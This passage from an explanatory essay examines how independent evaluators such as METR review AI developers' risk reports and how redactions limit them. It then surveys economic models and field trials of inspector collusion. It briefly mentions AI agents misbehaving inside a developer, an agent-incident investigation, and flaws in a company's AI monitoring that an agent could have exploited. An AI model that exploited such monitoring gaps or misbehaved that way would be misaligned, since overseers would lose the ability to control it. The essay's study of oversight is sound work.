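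### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its reviews for Anthropic, by contrast, METR publishes a separate opinion on a report that Anthropic has written. METR also reads the passages Anthropic leaves out of the public version.

The first of these reviews, in October 2025, covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025) received the unredacted report, written answers to its questions and a draft of a critical review by Anthropic's own staff. It also interviewed key employees. In its review, METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence. For a second review, in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages left out of the public version of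 Anthropic's report. It described the redactions and assessed Anthropic's argument.

Anthropic can revise a report after METR criticises it, and a review of only the revised version would hide the original faults. METR therefore published two versions of each of its next reviews and recommended the one that assessed the original report. In the May 2026 review, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was also too small and too vaguely worded to show much about risk. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests.

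On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR challenged the report's methods but still affirmed that the risk was low.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in all three of these 2026 reviews, while criticising the arguments for it. In the March review, for example, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Readers who suspect that METR conceded the conclusion Anthropic cared about most can check this reason without any confidential information.

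### The redactions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The question matters outside the company because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if models help to build better ones. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it.

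Anthropic used this right heavily. METR wrote in a statement, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR supplied a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they were meant to hide.

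Much of the report was still published. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It could also discuss unreleased models under code names.

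METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. This conclusion is much harder to assess because, as thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Readers cannot see where METR looked for bottlenecks, so they cannot judge how thorough the search was. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, on which its own staff partly disagreed.

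METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together, and that other experts might have read it differently. It accepted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for a question of this importance.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might have given others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would have increased the risks that worried METR.

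The second reason is serious, because information that speeds up AI research at Anthropic would probably speed it up elsewhere too. But the same information is worth a lot of money to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders cannot tell how many redactions Anthropic would have made for safety alone. They also cannot assume that the full evidence would have embarrassed the company, since the rapid progress that alarms regulators also attracts investors.

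McCandlish also said that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions, and the record supports this. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, an inconvenient thing for an evaluator to say. But that independence does not help readers check METR's conclusions.

### METR staff inside Anthropic

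Anthropic and METR agreed on more generous terms for a separate project in October 2026. The negotiations had been difficult. In September, Dario Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two anonymous people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI's published extracts contain the same restriction.

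By 15 October Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly challenge them as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

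The two accounts differ over customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters reports that METR cannot see them, while UA.News reports that Anthropic can ask METR to remove them. The second arrangement would be much better for readers, because an evaluator can say whether an omission matters only if it has seen what was left out.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute. The terms of recent engagements vary a good deal:

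| Engagement | Conclusions | Evidence | Saying that the developer removed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI could block those that depended on non-public information | OpenAI could block non-public information | Only in a text that OpenAI approved |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | No approval needed | Each company could redact or anonymise its own information | Yes, where METR thought it important |
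| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring | Broad summary only, subject to redaction | Full report for OpenAI only | No independent right |
| METR on faster research at Anthropic | Overall conclusions about risk free | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, lowest tier | Approval needed | Approval needed | Only in a text that Anthropic approves |
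| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, highest tier | No veto | Redactions in narrow categories | Yes, with a right to object |

Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. This is a sensible precaution against accidental leaks, but it also makes the freedom to publish a reward that evaluators may hope to earn. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore has a reason to please Anthropic, although there is no sign that it has softened its review.

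Some critics doubted that METR's team was large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had offered banks' resident examiners as a comparison, and Krell noted that large banks have whole teams of them. Anthropic could admit more people, but METR would struggle to supply them, since six is already more than a tenth of its full-time staff. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

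Other conditions could weaken embedded evaluation even where the evaluator can publish freely. One of Reuters's sources said the companies were discussing whether their employees should observe embedded teams at work. OpenAI had already escorted METR's and Redwood's researchers on its premises during the review of its monitoring. An employee with doubts about a safety decision may not mention them while a colleague is listening. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked for private interviews with staff. The companies were also considering a rule to stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but also make the evaluator more dependent on a single company and less able to compare it with others.

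The heavily redacted November report does not show how the new terms work, because that project began earlier and McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded evaluations. A similar investigation under the new terms would be a good test of them. If Anthropic can treat whatever drives its progress as "model architecture", the categories may be much broader than they seem.

### What secrecy protects, and what a redaction statement can settle

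Few people in this field think evaluators should publish everything they see. An evaluator that works with several developers could carry one company's methods to another, and a developer that feared this would show the evaluator less. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets. Some findings are also dangerous to publish. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that an AI agent could have exploited, and a full account published before OpenAI fixed them would have explained how to do so.

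Secrecy can also make people more candid. Anthropic let METR read an unfinished internal review in which its own staff criticised its risk report. If METR had been free to publish that draft, staff would probably have written the next one with press coverage in mind. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved inside the company, and METR counted this openness in OpenAI's favour. If evaluators had wider publication rights, developers might therefore share less with them, leaving the public with more complete reports based on less information.

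A redaction statement is meant to keep these benefits while telling readers whether anything important is missing. The one in the *Frontier Risk Report* says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR admitted this was a subjective judgement. The companies had also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR had not marked every removal.

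Such a statement applies only to the question the evaluator studied. Suppose Harrow concludes that Calder's model cannot break into a hospital's computers by itself, and Calder removes a paragraph on how much the model helped an inexperienced human attacker. Harrow can truthfully say that the redaction did not affect its conclusion. But the hospital's security manager, who worries mostly about inexperienced attackers, would have wanted that paragraph most.

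A reassuring statement is also more credible when the evaluator is willing to publish an unfavorable one. METR did so in November 2026, when it wrote that Anthropic had removed much of its best evidence. This gives readers some reason to believe METR when it says elsewhere that nothing important is missing. They have less reason to believe a new evaluator that needs the developer's approval and has never reported a troubling redaction.

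Even METR makes these judgements under pressure. Its August report on the Hugging Face incident, excerpted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens with the usual assurance that OpenAI redacted nothing else important. But Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR takes no fees from developers, and it was concerned about future investigations rather than its own income. Still, the people who decided which redactions were important had a reason to be lenient, and only someone else who had read the unredacted report could tell whether they were.

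## Economic models of collusion between inspector and inspected

Economists have studied lenient inspectors since the 1970s, mostly with three-party models. A principal, such as a government, relies on a supervisor for information about an agent, such as a factory owner. The agent wants the supervisor to withhold bad news. In AI evaluation, the developer is the agent, the evaluator is the supervisor and the public is the principal. Unlike most principals in these models, the public neither chooses nor pays the evaluator.

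### When a deal is possible

Calder and Harrow can illustrate the basic model, with invented numbers in an arbitrary unit of money. Harrow finds that Calder's new model helps users write dangerous malware. A report saying so would cost Calder 100 in delays and lost sales. If Harrow suppresses the finding, someone may discover this with probability *q*, and Harrow would then suffer a penalty *S* in fines, lost work and damage to its name. Harrow may also forgo a reward *R* that someone would have paid it for reporting the fault. It therefore needs at least *qS* + *R* to keep quiet, and a deal is possible if

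100 > *qS* + *R*.

If *q* is 0.1, *S* is 300 and there is no reward, the threshold is 30. Any payment between 30 and 100 leaves both sides better off. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, assume that the two sides divide the gain according to their bargaining power. If Calder and Harrow have equal bargaining power, Calder pays 65.

The calculation assumes that both sides care only about money, are indifferent to risk and know each other's stakes. They must also trust each other, because no court will enforce a bribe. After taking a bribe, an inspector could still threaten to report the offence and demand more. But as Polinsky and Shavell note, an inspector who hopes for further bribes has a reason to keep the bargain. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) similarly argues that long relationships make hidden deals easier to sustain, and that this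 helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. An evaluator that tests one developer's models for years will understand them better, but the evaluator and developer will also have more opportunities to return favours.

Harrow could also agree in advance not to run the malware tests. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a deal to stop monitoring from a deal to misreport what the supervisor found. Without the tests, there is no suppressed result for anyone to discover later, so the chance of discovery might be 0.02, which would lower the threshold from 30 to 6. The choice of tests therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the report.

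### Softening a report without a deal

Harrow, the evaluator, may have a reason to be lenient even if Calder, the developer, offers nothing. Suppose access to Calder's next model is worth 50 to Harrow, and Harrow puts its chance of being invited to evaluate it at 0.9 after a mild report and 0.5 after a harsh one. If a candid report would be harsh, writing it instead of a mild one reduces the expected value of future access by 50 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 20.

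Softening a report is also less risky than suppressing a finding, because Harrow can defend the wording as a matter of judgement. If an objection would bring a penalty of only 100, and the chance of an objection is still 0.1, the expected penalty is 10. Informal pressure alone is then enough to make Harrow soften the report.

Harrow's incentive to soften its report depends on how much the report affects its chance of being invited back. If Harrow expected the same chance whatever it reported, it would lose nothing by being candid, even if access were worth 5,000. This is the main economic argument for mandatory access. The incentive also depends on Harrow's beliefs, which may be wrong. Calder might have been willing to invite a harsh critic back, but Harrow will still soften its report if it doubts this.

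Fairly small changes would reverse the result. Harrow would do better to be candid if the chance of discovery were above 0.2, or if it thought a harsh report would lower its chance of an invitation only from 0.9 to 0.75. It would also be candid if its staff disliked misleading readers enough to give up 10 to avoid it.

Pressure probably affects a report's subjective judgments more than its measurements. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard information and a subjective assessment as an example of soft information. Harrow's count of how often the model wrote working malware is hard information because another tester could repeat the experiment, while its opinion that this rate is "manageable" is soft. Nobody can prove such an opinion false, so a lenient evaluator can safely publish an accurate number with a misleading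 description of it.

### Paying inspectors to stay honest

One remedy is to pay inspectors more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would be costly. Becker and Stigler (1974) considered this for law enforcers in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. An inspector could also put up a bond and lose it for misconduct. Both methods assume that the employer sometimes discovers a bribe and can then punish the inspector.

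The premium has to be large when discovery is unlikely. With a 0.1 chance of discovery, Harrow will refuse a bribe of 100 only if it stands to lose at least 1,000. It already stands to lose 300, so its future work would have to be worth 700 more than its next best option. If the chance of discovery were 0.2, a premium of 200 would be enough.

This remedy works if the party that wants honest reports controls the inspector's future work. In AI evaluation, the developer often controls it, by granting access or awarding the next contract. The evaluator then risks losing valuable work by being candid, so a more generous developer could make the problem worse.

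Tirole asked what happens when a supervisor and an agent can exchange favours the principal cannot see. In his example, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the employer can observe every payment between the two, a fixed salary is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. But if the engineer and worker can make hidden payments, the engineer always reports few faults and they share the worker's reward. In this extreme case, the engineer's reports are worthless and the employer would do better not to hire an engineer.

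Tirole expected most hidden transfers to be something other than money. The fixed fees that Apollo Research favours are weak against such transfers. They give the evaluator no reason to lie, but they don't compensate the evaluator for refusing a favour or losing an invitation.

The 1986 version of Tirole's model assumes that a supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. The principal can then prevent collusion by paying the supervisor so much for unwelcome evidence that the agent cannot profitably outbid the reward. Economists call this arrangement collusion-proof. In Harrow's case, a reward of 70 for reporting the fault is enough, because it raises the threshold from 30 to 100, Calder's entire gain from silence.

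The necessary reward grows with the developer's stake. If the report would cost Calder 200, the reward must rise from 70 to 170. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) reached this conclusion in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, using a model in which shareholders use an auditor to check on a manager who knows more than they do. Harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager may offer, and so the cost of preventing collusion. Kofman and Lawarree found that the harshest punishment is not the best one, even if the law sets no limit. By the same reasoning, strict penalties for unsafe AI models could make it harder to keep evaluators honest unless their protection improved too.

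Rewards also go to people who would have been honest without them. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996), the principal cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and must reward both for refusing a bribe. Suppose nine evaluators in ten are honest. Paying all ten evaluators 70 each for a finding costs 700 and prevents only one suppression. If the suppressed fault would do less than 700 of harm, tolerating some collusion is cheaper. Tolerating collusion may be reasonable for minor errors in a company's accounts, but much less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

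### Rewards that invite extortion

A reward for findings may also tempt an inspector to invent them. Suppose Calder's model is harmless and Harrow would face an expected penalty of 30 for reporting a false fault. Without a reward, Harrow can't credibly threaten to report one, because doing so would leave it worse off. With a reward of 70, Harrow would gain 40 from the false report. It can therefore demand money for its silence, and Calder would pay up to 100 to avoid the report.

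With these numbers, no reward prevents both problems, because the reward must be at least 70 to prevent suppression and at most 30 to prevent extortion. But if other testers can easily repeat Harrow's work, the chance of exposing an invented fault might be 0.5, and the expected penalty would rise to 150. Any reward between 70 and 150 would then prevent both. Rewards for findings therefore work much better for hard information than for soft information.

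*Corruption, extortion and evasion* (Hindriks, Keen and Muthoo, 1999) models tax inspectors who can take bribes to understate a taxpayer's income or demand money by threatening to overstate it. The model assumes that everyone is willing to be dishonest. The rich gain most because they have the most tax to evade and because an inspector can less credibly exaggerate an income that is already high. Among AI developers, a small company without the staff to rebut a false finding might be the most exposed to extortion.

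Polinsky and Shavell calculated how much bribery and extortion together weaken deterrence. In their example, the fine for an offence is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 11%, so an offender expects to pay $1,100. Inspectors have most of the bargaining power and accept bribes of $7,000 in place of the fine, which lowers the expected cost to $770. But innocent people also face a 3.3% chance that an inspector will threaten to frame them unless they pay $7,000, which gives them an expected cost of $231. Committing the offence therefore adds only $539 to a person's expected cost, less than half of the $1,100 it would add without corruption.

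They conclude that the best reward may be low, to discourage extortion and framing, or high, to discourage bribery. Surprisingly, their basic model implies that the state should not punish extortion, because an inspector who can no longer safely extort money from an innocent person may frame that person instead, which is worse. They accept that punishing extortion may be desirable under other assumptions.

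AI evaluators seem more likely to exaggerate their findings than to extort developers. An evaluator that depends on alarming findings for its donations and public reputation has a reason to describe an ambiguous result as alarming, and it may do so without demanding money from the developer.

### Paying inspectors to look

The reward in Tirole's model gives a supervisor a reason to report evidence it already has. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, studied how to pay for the work of finding evidence. In their model, an inspector who is willing to take bribes decides how hard to monitor a factory, while the factory decides how much to pollute. Surprisingly, a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution.

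Raising the penalty for taking bribes can weaken inspection, because the hope of a bribe can motivate an inspector to look for violations. Suppose that Harrow has to spend 30 to find the malware problem. A bribe of 65 minus an expected penalty of 30 leaves 35, so the search is worthwhile. If the penalty for taking a bribe rises from 300 to 500, the expected penalty becomes 50 and equal bargaining gives a bribe of 75. That leaves 25, which is less than the search costs, so Harrow stops looking. Calder then avoids even the bribe when its model is dangerous, so it has less reason to make the model safe.

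Mookherjee and Png find that bribery is an inefficient way to encourage monitoring and that society should eliminate it. In their model, inspectors instead receive rewards for the effort of finding violations. Polinsky and Shavell point out that their conclusion depends on assuming that fines can be as large as necessary.

Another weakness of rewards for catching offenders is that successful inspectors may run out of offenders to catch. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* makes this argument about law enforcers whose income depends on the number of detections. Because these enforcers expect strong deterrence to reduce their income, a government may be unable to get them to monitor intensively.

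*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the same problem among AI auditors. A government wants good audits but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. In the main example, a good auditor catches 60% of unsafe behaviour but loses 1 on each audit without government support, while a bad auditor catches nothing and breaks even. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before choosing how to behave. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the auditor is good.

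The model is evolutionary, which means that auditors and companies don't plan far ahead. They occasionally try something new and tend to copy whoever is doing better. The researchers compared two ways for a government to spend up to 1.2 per audit. "Adversarial incentives" are bounties for catching unsafe companies. "Vigilant incentives" pay every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it learns that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The auditor's average profit under each scheme follows from the paper's formulas:

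| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, bad auditor | Vigilant payment, good auditor | Vigilant payment, bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty never makes good auditing worthwhile at this price. Companies behave well as soon as a good auditor arrives, so the auditor has nothing to catch and loses its investment. Auditors learn to be bad, and companies remain unsafe wherever skipping precautions is profitable. The vigilant payment makes good auditing profitable when companies adjust to the auditor they face, as many learn to do.

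But vigilant payments also have a weakness, as the table's top row shows. If companies are always safe, a bad auditor keeps the full 1.2 and earns more than a good one. Auditors may then stop investing, and unsafe behaviour can return. This happens in the simulations, so vigilant payments reduce unsafe behaviour but don't end it. Mixing the schemes doesn't help. The benefit collapsed when bounties made up 20% of the payments, and it fell by less when they made up 10%.

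Bova and colleagues did not model collusion. They assumed 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and found that vigilant payments worked less well with only about ten companies. Even fewer companies train the most capable models. The scheme also requires a government that can discover what an auditor missed, and few governments could do this for unreleased models. The scheme might even discourage an auditor from admitting its mistakes, since an auditor that reported a fault it had missed earlier could lose its payment.

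### Adding a second inspector

If one inspector may collude, the principal can send a second to check the first. In their 1993 model, Kofman and Lawarree compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best contract may use occasional, random external audits, which can deter collusion because the internal auditor doesn't know which cases the external auditor will check.

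In Harrow's case, an honest second inspector who always finds a suppressed fault would have to check about 26% of reports to make every deal not worth making. These checks raise the total chance of discovery from 0.1 to one third, and the expected penalty from 30 to 100. If each check costs 40, the average cost is about 10 per report. This result depends on the second inspector not colluding. An AI developer usually chooses both evaluators, so both may soften the same finding for the same reason.

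Two reviewers can also share blind spots. Say that reviewer A misses a fault with probability *pA* and reviewer B misses it with probability *pB*. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss it is

*pA*·*pB* + ρ√(*pA*(1 − *pA*)·*pB*(1 − *pB*)).

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), both miss a fault with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, and the total is 0.12. Adding the second reviewer still reduces the share of missed faults from 20% to 12%, but that is three times the share that would be missed if the reviewers were independent.

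Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this reasoning to audits in which AI systems do some of the checking. In September 2026 they proposed grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects, and have since revised the scheme. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system | How far the evidence resists tampering |
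|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model, safeguards and software | The system can write its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different model version, but some shared software or hosting | The provider can rewrite its logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Outsiders can detect later changes to signed records |
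| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access | No component that learns from data | Outsiders can also detect records that the provider invented |

Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get a grade of 0 if it used the audited company's model to read that model's account of itself. Some AI evaluators do not fit neatly into one grade. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but the developer decides whether to invite it, so METR falls between grades 2 and 3 for control.

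The two researchers also calculated what share of faults different audits would catch and report. In one example, a company's internal team uses a second AI agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. This audit reports 5.9% of the faults in two categories and none in the other two, which leave no trace in such logs. An internal team with unrelated tools and verified records reports at least 51.6% in every category. An outside firm that has verified records but uses the audited company's model family reports 8.9% in its worst categories.

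These results seem to suggest that shared technology matters more than who pays the auditor, but they depend on assumptions about how pressure affects what auditors report. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, an outside firm paid by the audited company reports 90%, and an auditor appointed by a third party reports everything. They did not measure these figures. If outside firms reported only half of what they caught, who pays would matter much more. The researchers say that the percentages should not be treated as predictions, and that the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7% under other reasonable assumptions.

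### What silence reveals

All these remedies are meant to get the inspector to speak. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that readers can sometimes learn the truth even if nobody forces a company to disclose it. Suppose that every developer has an independent safety score between 0 and 100, which it can publish or withhold but not falsify. If readers assume that silent developers average 50, every developer with more than 50 will publish. Readers then realise that the silent ones average 25, so those with more than 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can assume that a silent developer has the lowest possible score.

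The argument holds only if readers know that a score exists, publication is cheap, and readers are suspicious enough to draw the conclusion. It fails when engagements are secret, because a silent developer may never have been evaluated.

Suppose instead that half of all developers have had an evaluation, that nobody knows which, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Developers that score below about 41 will now keep quiet, because readers cannot tell them apart from the developers without an evaluation, whose models are average. A sensible reader's best guess for any silent developer is also about 41, so a developer that scored 5 is treated as if it had scored 41. If readers knew that nine in ten developers had had an evaluation, this figure would fall to 24.

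Readers would therefore benefit from knowing that an evaluation had begun, even if they never saw the result, because the developer's silence would be some evidence that the result was bad. Confidentiality rules weaken that inference, since a developer with a good result may be keeping quiet to protect a trade secret.

### What models cannot show

A model can show that leniency would benefit an evaluator under certain conditions, but not that any evaluator acted on that incentive. Nobody has measured the chance that a softened AI safety report would be discovered, or how much evaluators think a harsh report would reduce their chance of being invited back. Plausible values for these two numbers can make either softening the report or being candid Harrow's best choice. Both people who already suspect evaluators and developers who want to dispel that suspicion can therefore choose values that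 give the answer they want.

Most of the models also treat an evaluator as a single person with a single aim. A real evaluator has a director who worries about access, a tester who wants credit for a discovery and perhaps a colleague who would resign rather than sign a misleading report. Professional pride could therefore make collusion less common than the models predict. Reports could also be more lenient than the models predict, because an evaluator that has worked closely with a developer for years may come to share its view of which risks matter. Rewards for candour would not make such an evaluator's reports stricter, because it would already be reporting what it believes.

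Economists have tested some of these predictions in trials in Gujarat, India, and Punjab, Pakistan, by changing how inspectors were paid or chosen and then checking their work.

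## Field and laboratory experiments on auditors and tax inspectors

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, some of the more polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm may serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when doing the work properly would have cost about 40,000 at a textile factory. At that price, auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

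The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial on all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. At the 233 plants, the researchers picked the auditor at random, and a central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

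Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of ordinary plants, whose auditors did not expect it. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, while the back-checks found only 41%. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor who only wanted to flatter a client would have had no reason to hide that, so many auditors had probably written down a safe number without measuring anything.

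The pattern was similar across all eight pollutants that the researchers compared. The approximate shares below follow from their regression estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | According to the auditor | According to the back-check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 85% | 56% |
| Reformed plants | 67% | 62% |

The reforms therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%, but did not end them. Auditors at reformed plants still reported 39% of dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

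Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the reformed plants than at the ordinary ones, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the reformed system. It also did not come from higher incomes making auditors more honest in general, because the extra money would have affected their work at both kinds of plant.

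About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

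The trial measured only the combined effect of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. They argue that the parts need one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. And an auditor assigned at random but paid less than the work costs would still have to invent readings. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

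There is weaker evidence about two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution at reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. That suggests the money mattered, although something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants outside the reform after one of their clients in that group received a surprise back-check. A government that adopted only central payment for AI evaluators could not cite Gujarat as proof that it would work.

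The Gujarat trial also avoided some of the main difficulties of AI evaluation. The law required the audit, so a plant that disliked its assigned auditor could not refuse to be tested, whereas a developer usually can. Still, about three in ten plants submitted no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were less likely to submit one. The back-checkers could also measure the same chimney with the same instruments under an agreed standard. To back-check an AI evaluation, a second team would need the developer to keep the same version of the model available, with the same safeguards switched off. Random assignment is also a problem when there are only a handful of developers.

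### Paying inspectors for what they find

Accuracy pay in Gujarat rewarded auditors for accurate readings, whether high or low. In Punjab, the provincial government used rewards closer to those in Tirole's model, paying tax staff more when they collected more. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken) describes a trial across the province's entire urban property tax department, which had 482 local units, each with an inspector, a clerk and a constable. The government chose 218 units by public lottery and assigned each to one of three bonus schemes. Many staff in these units at least doubled their salaries.

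All three schemes cost the government similar amounts, but they rewarded different things:

| Scheme | What determined the bonus | Extra revenue after two years | Government's return on the bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20–40% of revenue above a benchmark based on past years | 14% | 35% to 51% |
| Revenue plus | The same, adjusted for taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments | 10% | 14% to 28% |
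| Flexible bonus | A ranking by senior tax officials, who could use their own judgement | 6%, not clearly different from zero | −14% to 0% |

On average, the schemes raised revenue by about 10% compared with the units that had no bonus. The bargain between a collector and a taxpayer helps explain where the money came from. Suppose that an owner owes 100 in tax and the collector offers to record nothing. The owner would need to save at least 20 to make cheating worthwhile, mostly because of the risk that officials will seal the property. The collector would need at least 30 to make up for the risk and bad conscience. That leaves a gain of 50, and if they split it equally, the bribe is 55, which is the collector's 30 plus half of the gain.

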